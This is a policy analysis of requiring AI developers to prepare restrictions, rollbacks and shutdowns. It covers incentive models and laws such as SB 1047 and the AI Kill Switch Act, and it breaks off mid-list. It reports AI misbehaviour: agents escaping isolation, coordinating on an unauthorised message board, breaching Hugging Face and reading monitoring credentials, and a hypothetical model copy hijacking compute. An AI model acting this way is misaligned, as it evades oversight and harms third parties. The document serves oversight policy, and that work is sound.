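# Requiring AI developers to prepare deployment corrections: the role of regulators and standards bodies

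## What deployment corrections are and who could require them

A deployment correction is a restriction, rollback or shutdown that a developer applies to an AI model after release, in response to danger or harm. A restriction limits who may use the model or what it will do, a rollback replaces it with an earlier version, and a shutdown takes it out of service. A company that runs its model on its own servers can in principle make all three corrections. The policy question is whether to require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, to prepare for them in advance.

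OpenAI's experience with GPT-5 illustrates the decisions involved. According to *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, The Decoder's report on a Wall Street Journal investigation, OpenAI internally flagged the model as high-risk in summer 2025 because it could help people with limited education create biological hazards. Employees kept finding dangerous answers after release. Hundreds of users had asked ChatGPT about bioweapons and poisons, and some got step-by-step guides that staff thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts. It is unclear how much danger the answers added, since the same information may be available elsewhere.

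Suspending accounts stops the people a company has already caught, but other users can ask the same thing. A developer in this position, with perhaps only hours to act, therefore has to consider what else to switch off and for whom. It could filter every answer that touches on pathogens, but this would also turn away health researchers, which OpenAI's executives reportedly wanted to avoid. It could also send biology questions to an older, weaker model, keep the new model running only for customers who cannot do without it, or withdraw the new model altogether.

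### Five groups of corrections

*Deployment corrections*, a 2023 paper by O'Brien, Ee and Williams for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, sorts the available measures into limits on users, frequency of access, capabilities and uses, with shutdown as the last resort.

Limits on users are the most familiar kind of deployment correction. A developer can block particular people or groups, as OpenAI did, or keep an allowlist, a list of the only customers with access. Some allowlists exist from the day of release. For example, Google withheld Gemini 4 Argon from the general public in September 2026, as Digital Journal reported in *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A developer with this list ready has a middle course in an emergency, because it can cut off unknown users and keep others, such as emergency services, connected.

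Frequency limits cap how much people can use the model in a given time. In one of the paper's hypothetical scenarios, a company raises its hourly limit on prompts after a long period of safe use, which makes autonomous agents built on the model practical for the first time. Journalists then discover that opposition forces have used such agents in a campaign to destabilise a small country's government. The company restores the old limit for everyone except safety-critical customers on its allowlist. It lifts the limit several months later, after identifying the culprits and tightening its tracking.

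Limits on capabilities change what the model can do or will hand over. With output filtering, for example, software checks each answer and stops those that look like malware or a viral genome. A developer can also shorten the amount of text the model can take into account at once, stop customers from fine-tuning it (retraining it for their own purposes), or try to train a dangerous ability away. O'Brien and colleagues add a caution about retraining: the common method that relies on human feedback steers a model away from dangerous outputs and does not actually remove the ability to produce them. Anthropic built a capability limit into Claude Fable 5 from the start, according to Tyler Cowen's *A Dangerous Turn in AI Regulation*: biology questions went to the less powerful Opus 4.8. (Cowen, an economist, sits on an Anthropic advisory board.)

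Limits on use forbid certain applications without changing the model. A developer can bar its model from settings where failure could cause serious harm, such as self-driving cars, but this works only if the developer knows who its customers are and what they build. The developer can also cut the model's connection to other software so the model can no longer browse the web.

Shutdown ranges from withdrawing a model from the market to cutting power to the machines that host it or destroying the model. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its language model Galactica after three days because it produced fabricated information. Few businesses had come to rely on either by then. In the paper's scenario for full withdrawal, a company decides to cut off even its allowlisted customers, because attackers could use a rival's leaked model to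 break into those customers' accounts.

Rollback is not listed separately in this classification. It appears mostly as a fallback, meaning the older model, other software or human procedure that takes over when a developer restricts a model. An earlier version may have the same fault, so the paper also allows for pulling previous versions.

Developers can combine these measures and order them from mild to severe, matching each to how serious and urgent the danger is. Such a graduated response has since appeared in a U.S. Congress bill, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which refers to a "graduated deployment-corrections framework".

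### What has to exist before an incident

O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up, a sequence they adapt from a guide to computer security incidents by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

A developer starts preparing by defining triggers, the findings that would start a correction. For a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, the authors suggest acting on evidence that somebody has used it to design a dangerous new pathogen, or has used much the same abilities to design a harmless organism. Either finding would prompt an emergency meeting, after which the company would restrict the model to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation until it had fixed the problem. Counting the harmless design as a trigger lets a developer act before anyone has made anything dangerous.

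The tools have to work by the time a trigger fires, and somebody must have the authority to use them. Some decisions have to be made faster than people can make them. A filter has to block a pathogen design automatically, for example, because the damage may be done once a user has received it. For decisions that need judgement, a company must settle in advance who will make them. The authors suggest giving the job to a security operations centre, a team that typically watches a company's systems around the clock. They also mention the cord that lets any worker on Toyota's production line stop the line.

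In their last scenario, about 15% of requests to a newly released model return answers unrelated to the question between one and two in the morning, and the share rises to 30% over the next hour. An automatic limit cuts off most users when 3% of responses count as unsatisfactory. By five o'clock the security team has concluded that a hack is under way, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader consults the playbook and orders an emergency shutdown without asking anyone. The cause turns out to be a copy of the model, which had been hijacking requests meant for other copies in order to gain computing power.

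The signal a company monitors also greatly affects when the automatic cut-off triggers. In the scenario, only about one bad answer in ten reaches a human who can complain about it. If the limit is based on complaints as a share of all responses, a 15% failure rate produces a complaint rate of at most 1.5%, and the cut-off triggers only when failures reach about 30%.

A contract that guarantees customers minimum uptime pressures the developer to restore a dangerous model, so O'Brien and colleagues want exceptions for extraordinary cases, a clause that permits corrections, and clear refund terms before release. They would also contractually require any partner company that holds its own copy of the model to follow the developer's decisions. Customers in safety-critical work should have a written plan for falling back on an earlier model, ordinary software or human operators.

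Monitoring supplies the evidence for the triggers through repeated capability tests, automatic scanning of prompts and answers, user complaints, and press reports. Staff then have to separate real incidents from approved tests and false alarms. If the company sets its alert thresholds too low, they may learn to treat every alert as a false alarm.

In the execution stage, the developer warns the authorities and other affected companies, judges how serious the incident is, and contains it before attempting a repair. Disabling one account may be enough to contain it, but if the user has already circulated a pathogen design, the developer can only try to prevent a similar incident. The repair may take much longer than containment, because the developer has to test that a change to the model fixed the vulnerability without creating another.

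During follow-up, the company decides whether to restore the model at all. O'Brien and colleagues want outsiders to help test a repaired model, and they set an extremely high bar for restoring one that has shown it can cause a catastrophe. The company also informs customers, starting with the safety-critical ones, and works out why its earlier checks missed the fault.

### A tentative case for compulsion

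Most of this advice is for developers, and O'Brien and colleagues say little about why developers should be required to follow it. They write that policymakers or standard-setting organisations "may also have a role" in mandating preparation or setting standards for it, "to overcome initial inertia" and encourage adoption across the industry. They do not define inertia, but it can fairly be read as developers' tendency to leave corrections unprepared because preparing costs money now and the benefit is uncertain or goes to others.

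The recommendations at the end of the paper are no firmer. The authors ask policymakers to "explore levers" for encouraging or mandating the work. Every correction depends on the developer keeping control over access to its model, but the authors say it is unclear whether regulation could require this, and they leave the question to further research. O'Brien (2024), in a summary also titled *Deployment corrections*, says policymakers "could also consider requiring" developers to keep such control, or to maintain response plans and make them available to agencies.

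Neither text offers evidence that a mandate would leave developers better prepared. The 2023 paper cites precedents for what a government can demand. US rules require healthcare and financial firms to have procedures for security incidents, nuclear operators had to submit emergency plans with their licence applications, and chemical facilities had to submit security plans that the government could reject. The paper does not examine how well these rules worked.

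The proposal also covers only models that people access through an interface the developer controls. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, and its developer cannot withdraw the copies. O'Brien and colleagues call their restrictions "largely unenforceable" for such models.

### Forms of requirement and who issues them

"Requiring deployment corrections" can mean several different things in law.

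| Form | What it does | Who issues it |
|---|---|---|
| Capability requirement | Obliges a developer to be technically able to carry out named corrections | A legislature, or a regulator acting under a statute |
| Plan requirement | Obliges a developer to write, and usually publish or file, its procedure for responding to incidents | A legislature, or a regulator acting under a statute |
| Correction order | Instructs a developer to restrict, suspend or withdraw a particular model | A government department or agency with the legal power to do so |
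| Technical standard | Specifies how a correction should work or how to test it | A standards body |

A developer can meet a requirement to have a plan and still be unable to carry it out. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reproduces part of the safety policy of Magic, a company that builds AI for writing code. The policy provides for measures to "disable dangerous capabilities of our models once detected", such as trained refusals and output monitoring, and Magic promises the full set later. A regulator reading it would learn what Magic intended, but not whether the measures worked or how long they would take to apply. A developer that meets only a capability requirement may have a working switch but no agreed rule about who can use it.

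Correction orders come after a danger has appeared, or after officials believe it has. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic's powerful Fable model* reports that Claude Fable 5 went offline days after its release on 9 June 2026, when a US order restricted the model for foreign nationals. Cowen argues that taking the model down for everyone was the only practical way to comply. If he is right, the order affected far more people than its terms covered because there was no usable tool for separating foreign nationals from other users. Legislators who want a standing power of this kind would also have to decide who could trigger an AI "kill switch", what it would shut off and when its use would be justified, all of which Frazier (2026) argues remain unclear in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*.

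A regulator is a public authority whose powers come from statute. Depending on the statute, it can make binding rules, demand documents, inspect companies and fine them. The statutory basis for regulating AI in the United States is limited. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) describes a mixture of state laws and executive orders, with no single comprehensive federal law. That may change. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that members of both parties support bills that would create a mandatory risk framework for frontier developers.

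A standards body writes technical specifications but cannot itself punish companies that ignore them. NIST is one, although it is part of the US government. Others include ISO, which works internationally, and CEN-CENELEC, which works in Europe. Developers have to follow their specifications only when a law or contract requires it. NIST already publishes voluntary recommendations for organisations that intend to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" AI systems whose performance departs from their intended use.

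Legislators still have reason to want standards. A statute can require developers to be able to roll back a model, but somebody has to specify how quickly they must do it and how to test that they can. That technical work is at an early stage. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) finds that existing approaches to incident response do not fit the particular risks of frontier AI, and calls for standardised playbooks on decisions such as when to freeze fine-tuning, revoke access or roll back a version. It recommends testing the playbooks in studies and exercises before the industry adopts them widely.

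## Why developers may leave corrections unprepared

"Inertia" covers two problems. A developer may never build the tools for a correction, because most of the benefit would go to other people. Or it may have the tools but not use them, because its customers would move to a rival whose model has the same flaw.

O'Brien and colleagues list what a company risks when it withdraws a model. Customers' products break, which damages the developer's reputation. Revenue stops during the outage, and some customers never come back. The developer may also face legal trouble if its contracts did not allow for a withdrawal. O'Brien and colleagues expect developers to respond by building too little of the infrastructure they need, or by setting too high a threshold for using it.

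They do not quantify any of this. The numbers in the two models below illustrate how the incentives work and are not estimates of real costs.

### When most of the benefit goes to others

Suppose preparation costs a developer $40m a year, which pays for monitoring, a tested fallback, overnight on-call staff and regular drills. Each year there is a 2% chance of a serious incident, in which preparation would avert $10bn of harm. The developer would bear 10% of that harm through lawsuits, lost customers and damage to its own systems, and other people would bear the rest.

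Preparation averts an expected $200m of harm each year (2% of $10bn), of which $20m would fall on the developer. A company that considers only its own finances will not spend $40m a year to save $20m, so society forgoes a net gain of $160m a year.

The same reasoning works for any set of numbers. Let c be the yearly cost of preparation, p the yearly chance of an incident, H the harm that preparation averts, and s the share of it that the developer bears. Then:

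- preparation is worthwhile for society when p × H > c;
- preparation is worthwhile for the developer when s × p × H > c.

With the other numbers fixed, preparation benefits society when the yearly chance of an incident exceeds 0.4%, but it benefits the developer only when that chance exceeds 4%. A mandate can help when the chance is between those two values. Below 0.4%, it would make companies spend more than the danger justifies, and above 4%, they would prepare anyway.

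O'Brien and colleagues describe catastrophic risks from AI as highly uncertain and without direct precedent, and nobody knows the true chance of a catastrophe. Two people can accept this whole argument and still disagree about a mandate because one puts that chance at 2% a year and the other at 0.2%.

The share of a loss that the developer would bear matters as much as the probability of the loss. A company with $1bn of assets cannot pay for more than $1bn of harm, so it bears at most 10% of a $10bn loss, however strict the law on liability. Victims may also struggle to prove that a particular model contributed to their injury, which lowers the share further.

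Legislators could close the gap by making developers liable for more of the harm. In this example, the developer prepares once its share exceeds 20%. Liability lets the company choose how to prepare, but it is a weaker deterrent when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Alternatively, a regulator could penalise developers for being unprepared. The penalty would have to cost the company more than $20m a year on average. The regulator could act before anyone is harmed, but it would need to be able to tell a prepared company from an unprepared one.

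Whether preparation is worth paying for also depends on how well it works. If it costs $40m a year and the annual chance of an incident is 2%, it has to avert at least $2bn of harm per incident to justify its cost.

### When a rival will not follow

Suppose two rival developers discover that their released models share a dangerous flaw. Different developers' models do share weaknesses. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI have all disclosed incidents in which models under test reached outside systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

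Correcting the flaw costs a company C = $10 million. If only one company corrects it, that company also loses customers worth S = $30 million to its rival. Leaving the flaw in place costs a company D = $25 million in expected lawsuits and lost reputation. Each company has to decide without knowing what the other will do.

| | B corrects | B leaves the flaw |
|---|---|---|
| A corrects | A: −10, B: −10 | A: −40, B: +5 |
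| A leaves the flaw | A: +5, B: −40 | A: −25, B: −25 |

If B corrects, A loses 10 by correcting too, but gains 5 by leaving the flaw, since the new customers are worth more than the expected damage. If B leaves the flaw, A loses 40 by correcting and only 25 by leaving it. A therefore does better by leaving the flaw whatever B does, and B faces the same choice. In this prisoner's dilemma, each developer loses 25, although each would have lost only 10 if both had corrected.

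A penalty F on any company that leaves the flaw can change the outcome. When B leaves the flaw, A prefers to correct if

−C − S > −D − F, which means F > C + S − D.

When B corrects, A prefers to correct if −C > S − D − F, which gives the same condition. With these numbers, F must exceed 10 + 30 − 25 = 15. At a penalty of 16, if B corrects, A loses 11 by leaving the flaw and 10 by correcting it. If B does not correct, A loses 41 by leaving the flaw and 40 by correcting it. Both companies therefore correct, and neither pays the penalty.

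F is the penalty a company expects, which is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. The fine has to exceed 30 if a regulator catches half of the companies that leave a flaw in place, and 60 if it catches a quarter.

When customers switch, one company loses what the other gains, so S cancels out for society. The company that might lose them still counts them as a cost. It can therefore refuse a correction that costs 10 and would save it 25, a figure that excludes the harm to the public.

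The result depends on several assumptions:

- **Lost customers go to the rival.** If they simply stop using AI models, a company whose rival corrects compares −10 with −25 and corrects as well. The companies then need only assurance about each other's intentions.
- **Leaving the flaw is cheap enough.** If liability or damage to reputation raised D above 40, each company would correct alone. The same happens if S falls below 15, for example because banks and hospitals prefer a supplier that withdraws dangerous products.
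- **The companies meet only once.** Suppose similar flaws keep appearing and each company corrects as long as the other does. Breaking the arrangement brings a company 15 more now and 15 less in every later round. It pays to keep to the arrangement if the company gives each round at least half the weight of the one before. But each company must be able to see whether the other really made the correction.
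- **The penalty reaches both companies.** If B operates beyond the regulator's reach, A corrects and loses 40 while B gains 5. A's customers then move to a model that still has the flaw.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that reducing competitive pressure may need an international regime. They also worry that open-weight models may soon match the abilities that led a company to restrict its own model. A company that expects this has less reason to give up revenue for a correction that will protect people only briefly.

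Preparation and willingness to act also affect each other. Suppose a good fallback cuts the cost of correcting from 10 to 5 and the value of lost customers from 30 to 15. Acting alone then costs 20, which is less than the 25 that the flaw would cost, so the company corrects whatever its rival does. A rule that only requires preparation could therefore make corrections more likely too. But a company gains nothing by building a fallback if it expects never to use it for fear of losing customers to rivals.

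### What developers have prepared without a mandate

There is little published evidence on whether developers prepare corrections voluntarily, and most of it comes from the companies themselves. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI developers' safety practices, found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. This is only weak evidence that developers are failing to prepare corrections, because a reporting framework governs what a company tells the authorities. A company that hasn't published one could still be able to withdraw a model within minutes.

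OpenAI told the institute that it could rapidly roll back its models worldwide and restrict functions such as the use of outside tools. It also described formal response plans with escalation thresholds and staff on call. In April 2025, it had already rolled back an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering.

The GPT-4o case shows that OpenAI could roll back a deployed model and was willing to do so without a legal order. But this was about as easy as a rollback can be. Customers kept a working service, and returning to a version without the fault improved the product, so the company had little revenue to lose. Rolling back a model to remove a dangerous ability that customers value would be harder, because the developer could lose more revenue.

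Z.ai, a Chinese developer, gave a more specific answer to the same survey. It reported that it could roll a model back worldwide within 12 hours and had tested this in the past year. It also reported holding at least one live emergency drill, naming an incident commander and setting up a round-the-clock duty roster. These are the company's own claims, and the preparations may not be purely voluntary, since Chinese rules already require providers to remove unlawful content, adjust their models where necessary and report to the authorities. The institute points out that these rules do not directly address catastrophic risks.

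Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI signed an agreement through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to tell one another about exploitable flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities. This could help rivals discover flaws they have in common. The Future of Life Institute found that the details of how companies use the agreement were unclear, and found no public evidence that xAI systematically shares such information.

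A change at Anthropic is stronger evidence that competition discourages companies from acting alone. The company had pledged to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that it dropped this pledge in February 2026 and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This condition closely follows the logic of the payoff table, in which a pause is viable only when customers have no comparable alternative. However, the pledge was about developing new models, so Anthropic could still be willing to withdraw one already in use.

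### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 shows one developer's readiness in much more detail. During cybersecurity tests, OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack.

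The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so stopping it was not strictly a deployment correction. But it required much the same things: working alerts, agreed triggers, people with the authority to act, and knowledge of where the model was running. The timeline below follows OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board, and instances of forbidden internet access. |
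| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. Responders trace the activity to a cybersecurity test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders find that someone has gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI takes it offline and revokes the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume. |
| 8 July | Agents reach the public internet again. |
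| 11–13 July | Agents compromise parts of Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face publicly discloses an intrusion. |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data. |
| 19 July | A new alert arrives at 12:03 UTC. Responders begin stopping the tests at 17:37. |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence linking its agents to the intrusion, informs Hugging Face and begins containment. |
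| 21 July | OpenAI publicly discloses its role. |
| 23 July | Staff report that they have shut down all work involving the prototype's model family. |
| 25 July | OpenAI stops all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. |
| 29 July | OpenAI shuts down one more version from the same family, which it had identified after the 23 July shutdown. |

Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI knew of its own involvement. Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's announcement came five days later.

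OpenAI had an alert 22 days before the one that led it to stop the tests. After the later alert, on 19 July, about five and a half hours passed before OpenAI first tried to stop the tests. In that time, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that these included credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. A delay of hours can therefore put at risk the systems a company needs for a shutdown.

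OpenAI took until 29 July, ten days after the alert, to shut down the last version it found, even though it controlled all the computers involved. A company cannot quickly withdraw a model if it does not know where every copy is running, so it is worth testing in advance whether it can find them all.

OpenAI was slow partly because the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know about the message board that colleagues had noticed in May. They therefore fixed the damaged service and let the tests restart. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

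The incident partly fits the under-investment model. OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans. It used this software on many training runs and on most internal use of its coding agents, but not on these tests. The company estimates that the version in use in August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be generous, because OpenAI had by then studied the incident to improve its monitoring. Still, extending an existing tool to the riskiest tests would probably have cost little compared with the damage.

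Other parts fit less well. OpenAI bore much of the damage itself, including the compromise of its own research systems, so it had a strong private reason to prevent the incident. Its report does not indicate that the on-call staff let the test run to save money. They appear to have misjudged what they were seeing. A larger fine might not have changed that decision, but a rule that made unauthorised communication between agents a reason to stop might have.

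OpenAI is now adding triggers to its response plan for behaviour such as attempts to get around security controls, and is specifying who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Staff continued the 27 June test because they saw no need to stop it, but the new rule would require evidence that it was safe to continue.

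O'Brien and colleagues recommended much the same preparations in 2023. OpenAI had told the Future of Life Institute that its plans already included escalation thresholds, but these evidently did not lead staff to stop the June test. If a regulator had asked only whether OpenAI had a response plan, the company could truthfully have said that it did.

METR's report cannot confirm most of this timeline, so the account of detection and containment comes largely from OpenAI. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Their work did not cover OpenAI's own investigation or its planned repairs, and the company could redact non-public information. METR also says that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in influenced some judgement calls in drafting and redaction,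 though it stands by its conclusions.

### The pauses that followed

Besides stopping the tests, OpenAI had by late August paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI says this work came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026).

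These pauses are evidence that a company can sometimes act alone despite competition. No statute required them, and at least OpenAI's were expensive.

But these pauses are a poor guide to what a developer would do with a product already on sale. The companies halted training and testing, so customers could keep using the models they had paid for. In the payoff table's terms, S was small, at least in the short run. D was large and growing. By late August, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and other states had asked it to preserve documents, Axios reports. A self-interested company would pause under those conditions. It would find it much harder to withdraw a profitable model while a rival kept selling one with the same flaw.

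The pauses also came after incidents, so they show that a developer can react strongly to a danger that has become public, but not that it would spend $40m a year on one that may never appear.

### What the White House Accord commits companies to

The US government's response to these incidents was a voluntary agreement. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

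1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
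4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The Accord comes closest to deployment corrections in its commitment to fix problems. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces a passage in which the signatories say companies need controls to ensure that "any issues are promptly identified and resolved". None of the four layers mentions a rollback, a shutdown, a fallback for customers or a deadline for acting. A company could honour the commitment by withdrawing a dangerous model or by leaving it in use while working on a repair.

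The signatories also left the checking largely to themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord sets up no common, government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. The companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards. Trump described the Accord as morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine. But the signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

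The approach has since become more specific. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that administration officials and the companies set on 3 December for the first steps. By 31 December 2026, the companies should have an internal team and an external auditor, and should announce a process for controls that keep models out of other systems. By 31 January 2027, they should have minimum internal standards, and they will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review their compliance.

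The Accord could still affect incentives. A company that breaks a public promise to the president may lose more reputation than one that never made it, which would raise D. In the example above, D would have to rise by more than 15 before a company corrected alone. Regular meetings could also support repeated cooperation, in which each company corrects because the other does. But each company would need to see what its rivals have done, and under the Accord the auditors report to a committee of the audited company's own board. There is also no penalty for leaving a flaw in place, so F is zero.

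### Why companies ask for binding rules

OpenAI signed a voluntary accord in the same month that it asked for compulsory rules, a request Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). The company had already explained its reasoning. *A blueprint for a federal framework*, published by OpenAI, argues that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules and safeguards. OpenAI does not want decisions about the pace of AI development to rest with "any one lab, company, or special interest group".

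A company can have a commercial reason to ask for penalties that could fall on itself. In the payoff table, each company loses 25 without a penalty. With a penalty above 15 that applies to both, each corrects, loses only 10 and never pays the fine. A company can therefore sincerely want a rule and still refuse to follow it alone, because it would then lose 40.

Public-interest and commercial reasons both support the request, but other motives could also produce it. Preparation has fixed costs, so a requirement that costs $40m a year is a small expense for a very large developer but could ruin a new competitor. A company under investigation also benefits from appearing cooperative. However, OpenAI published its blueprint before the July incident, so the request cannot be only a response to the trouble that followed.

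Support for binding rules in general is weak evidence of support for a requirement to prepare corrections. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a US policy organisation that reviewed OpenAI's blueprint in June, identifies the blueprint's most important requirements as evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports, third-party audits and a condition for selling to the government. It argues that these form a sequence, and criticises OpenAI for presenting them as a list of obligations without stating the prerequisites. The four requirements would mostly help a government find out that a model is dangerous. A developer could meet all of them and still be unable to take the model out of service quickly.

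## Laws requiring the technical ability to restrict or shut down a model

California's legislature passed a capability requirement in 2024, and members of the US Congress and the UK Parliament proposed others in 2026.

### California's vetoed shutdown duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to AI models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and to some expensive modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown".

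A full shutdown meant ending training and switching off the model and all its derivatives, including exact copies and copies combined with other software. The duty covered only models and derivatives that the developer controlled, as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) also reported, so it excluded open-weight copies on other people's computers. Because the duty began before training, it applied to models that the developer had not yet released.

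The bill would have required a developer to describe in detail, in a written plan, when it would shut a model down, and to make senior staff responsible for following that plan. From 2026, the developer would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year. When shutting a model down, it would have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

The duty's main weakness for deployment corrections was that it covered only complete shutdown. A company that could shut its model down would have complied even if it could not block a single group of users, disable one dangerous ability or return customers to an earlier version. Such a company has to shut the model down for every customer or do nothing, so it has more reason to hesitate than one with milder options.

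An earlier version of the bill would also have required operators of large computer clusters to be able to shut down any resources a customer was using to train an advanced model, according to a California Assembly committee's analysis. This safeguard could work even if a developer refused to act or had lost control of its own systems.

Many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, strongly opposed the bill (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state Senate, he argued that a threshold based on cost and computing power could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic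 functions" of a large system. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

The objection about small models applies to any shutdown duty with a cost threshold, since the duty would not cover a dangerous model below the threshold. The objection about settings is weaker here, because the developer needs the same switch whether a customer uses the model to draft recipes or to control industrial machinery. The setting matters more when someone decides whether to use the switch, since a shutdown that inconveniences the first customer could endanger the second customer's factory.

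Newsom's veto is poor evidence that a shutdown requirement is unworkable or politically impossible, because he did not criticise that requirement. He also wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

### Who the AI Kill Switch Act would cover

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the US House on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face. Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, 'AI Kill Switch' Bill Was Introduced* (2026) reports that the draft on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed any intrusion. The sponsors added the breach to their argument later. Some press accounts treat the bill as a reaction to OpenAI's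 disclosure, including Nairametrics' *AI Kill Switch* (2026), which calls it a direct response.

The U.S. Congress record lists the introduced bill, H.R. 9917, under the same long title as the draft. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) describes the introduced bill's thresholds, deadlines, penalties and testing exclusion, which all match the draft. A major change is therefore unlikely, but smaller changes of wording are possible and would matter for some of the points below.

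The U.S. Congress draft would amend the Homeland Security Act. It gives the main powers to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who would act through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), as Tom's Hardware reports. "Covered technology" means an AI system whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at US cloud prices. A company is a "covered entity" if it meets three conditions:

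- it operates covered technology, or a system that incorporates it;
- it makes the technology available to others, for example through a programming interface or a hosted service;
- together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year.

Companies that offer a model only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt.

The definition could include a company that builds its product on someone else's model. If that product earned enough, the company would have to be able to shut down the underlying model, although it could probably only cut off its own customers. The company that runs the model would need to carry out the rest of the shutdown.

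The revenue condition raises a harder problem, because a newly released model has no revenue from the previous year. Suppose a developer releases its first large model in March 2027 and earns $3 billion from it by December. The developer becomes a covered entity in January 2028, ten months after release. If it instead releases the model in November 2027 and earns $100 million by the end of the year, it stays outside the law until January 2029, fourteen months after release, however much it earns in 2028. By then it may have replaced the model with a more capable one, for which the count would start again.

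An established developer might also be able to use this gap, depending on how a court or the Secretary reads "such technology". If the phrase means one particular model, each new release is initially exempt. Broadband Breakfast and Tom's Hardware both describe the test as revenue from the model. However, the draft then requires a covered entity to be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity". A company that qualifies through an older model's earnings could therefore have to be able to stop its new model too. On this wider reading, only companies without an older high-earning model would be exempt.

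The same ambiguity affects models that a developer uses only internally. A company that offers no model to others is outside the law on any reading, but many developers sell one model and keep a stronger one for their own research. Broadband Breakfast reads the bill as covering only systems offered to third parties. On the wider reading, the bill would also cover the internal model, because the definition of covered technology depends only on the cost of the computing power.

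The Secretary could fix both problems by rule, since the draft requires the Secretary to update the two definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after that, taking into account what the technology can do and how companies deploy it. The simplest fix would be to count a company's revenue from all its AI systems. That would still miss a new company with no revenue, so a rule aimed at dangerous models would work better if it applied from the day of release. Newsom's objection about small models also still applies to the $100 million threshold.

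### Four abilities and an optional graduated response

The Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring each covered entity to maintain the technical ability to:

1. stop inference, the process in which a model runs and produces answers or actions;
2. end users' access to the model;
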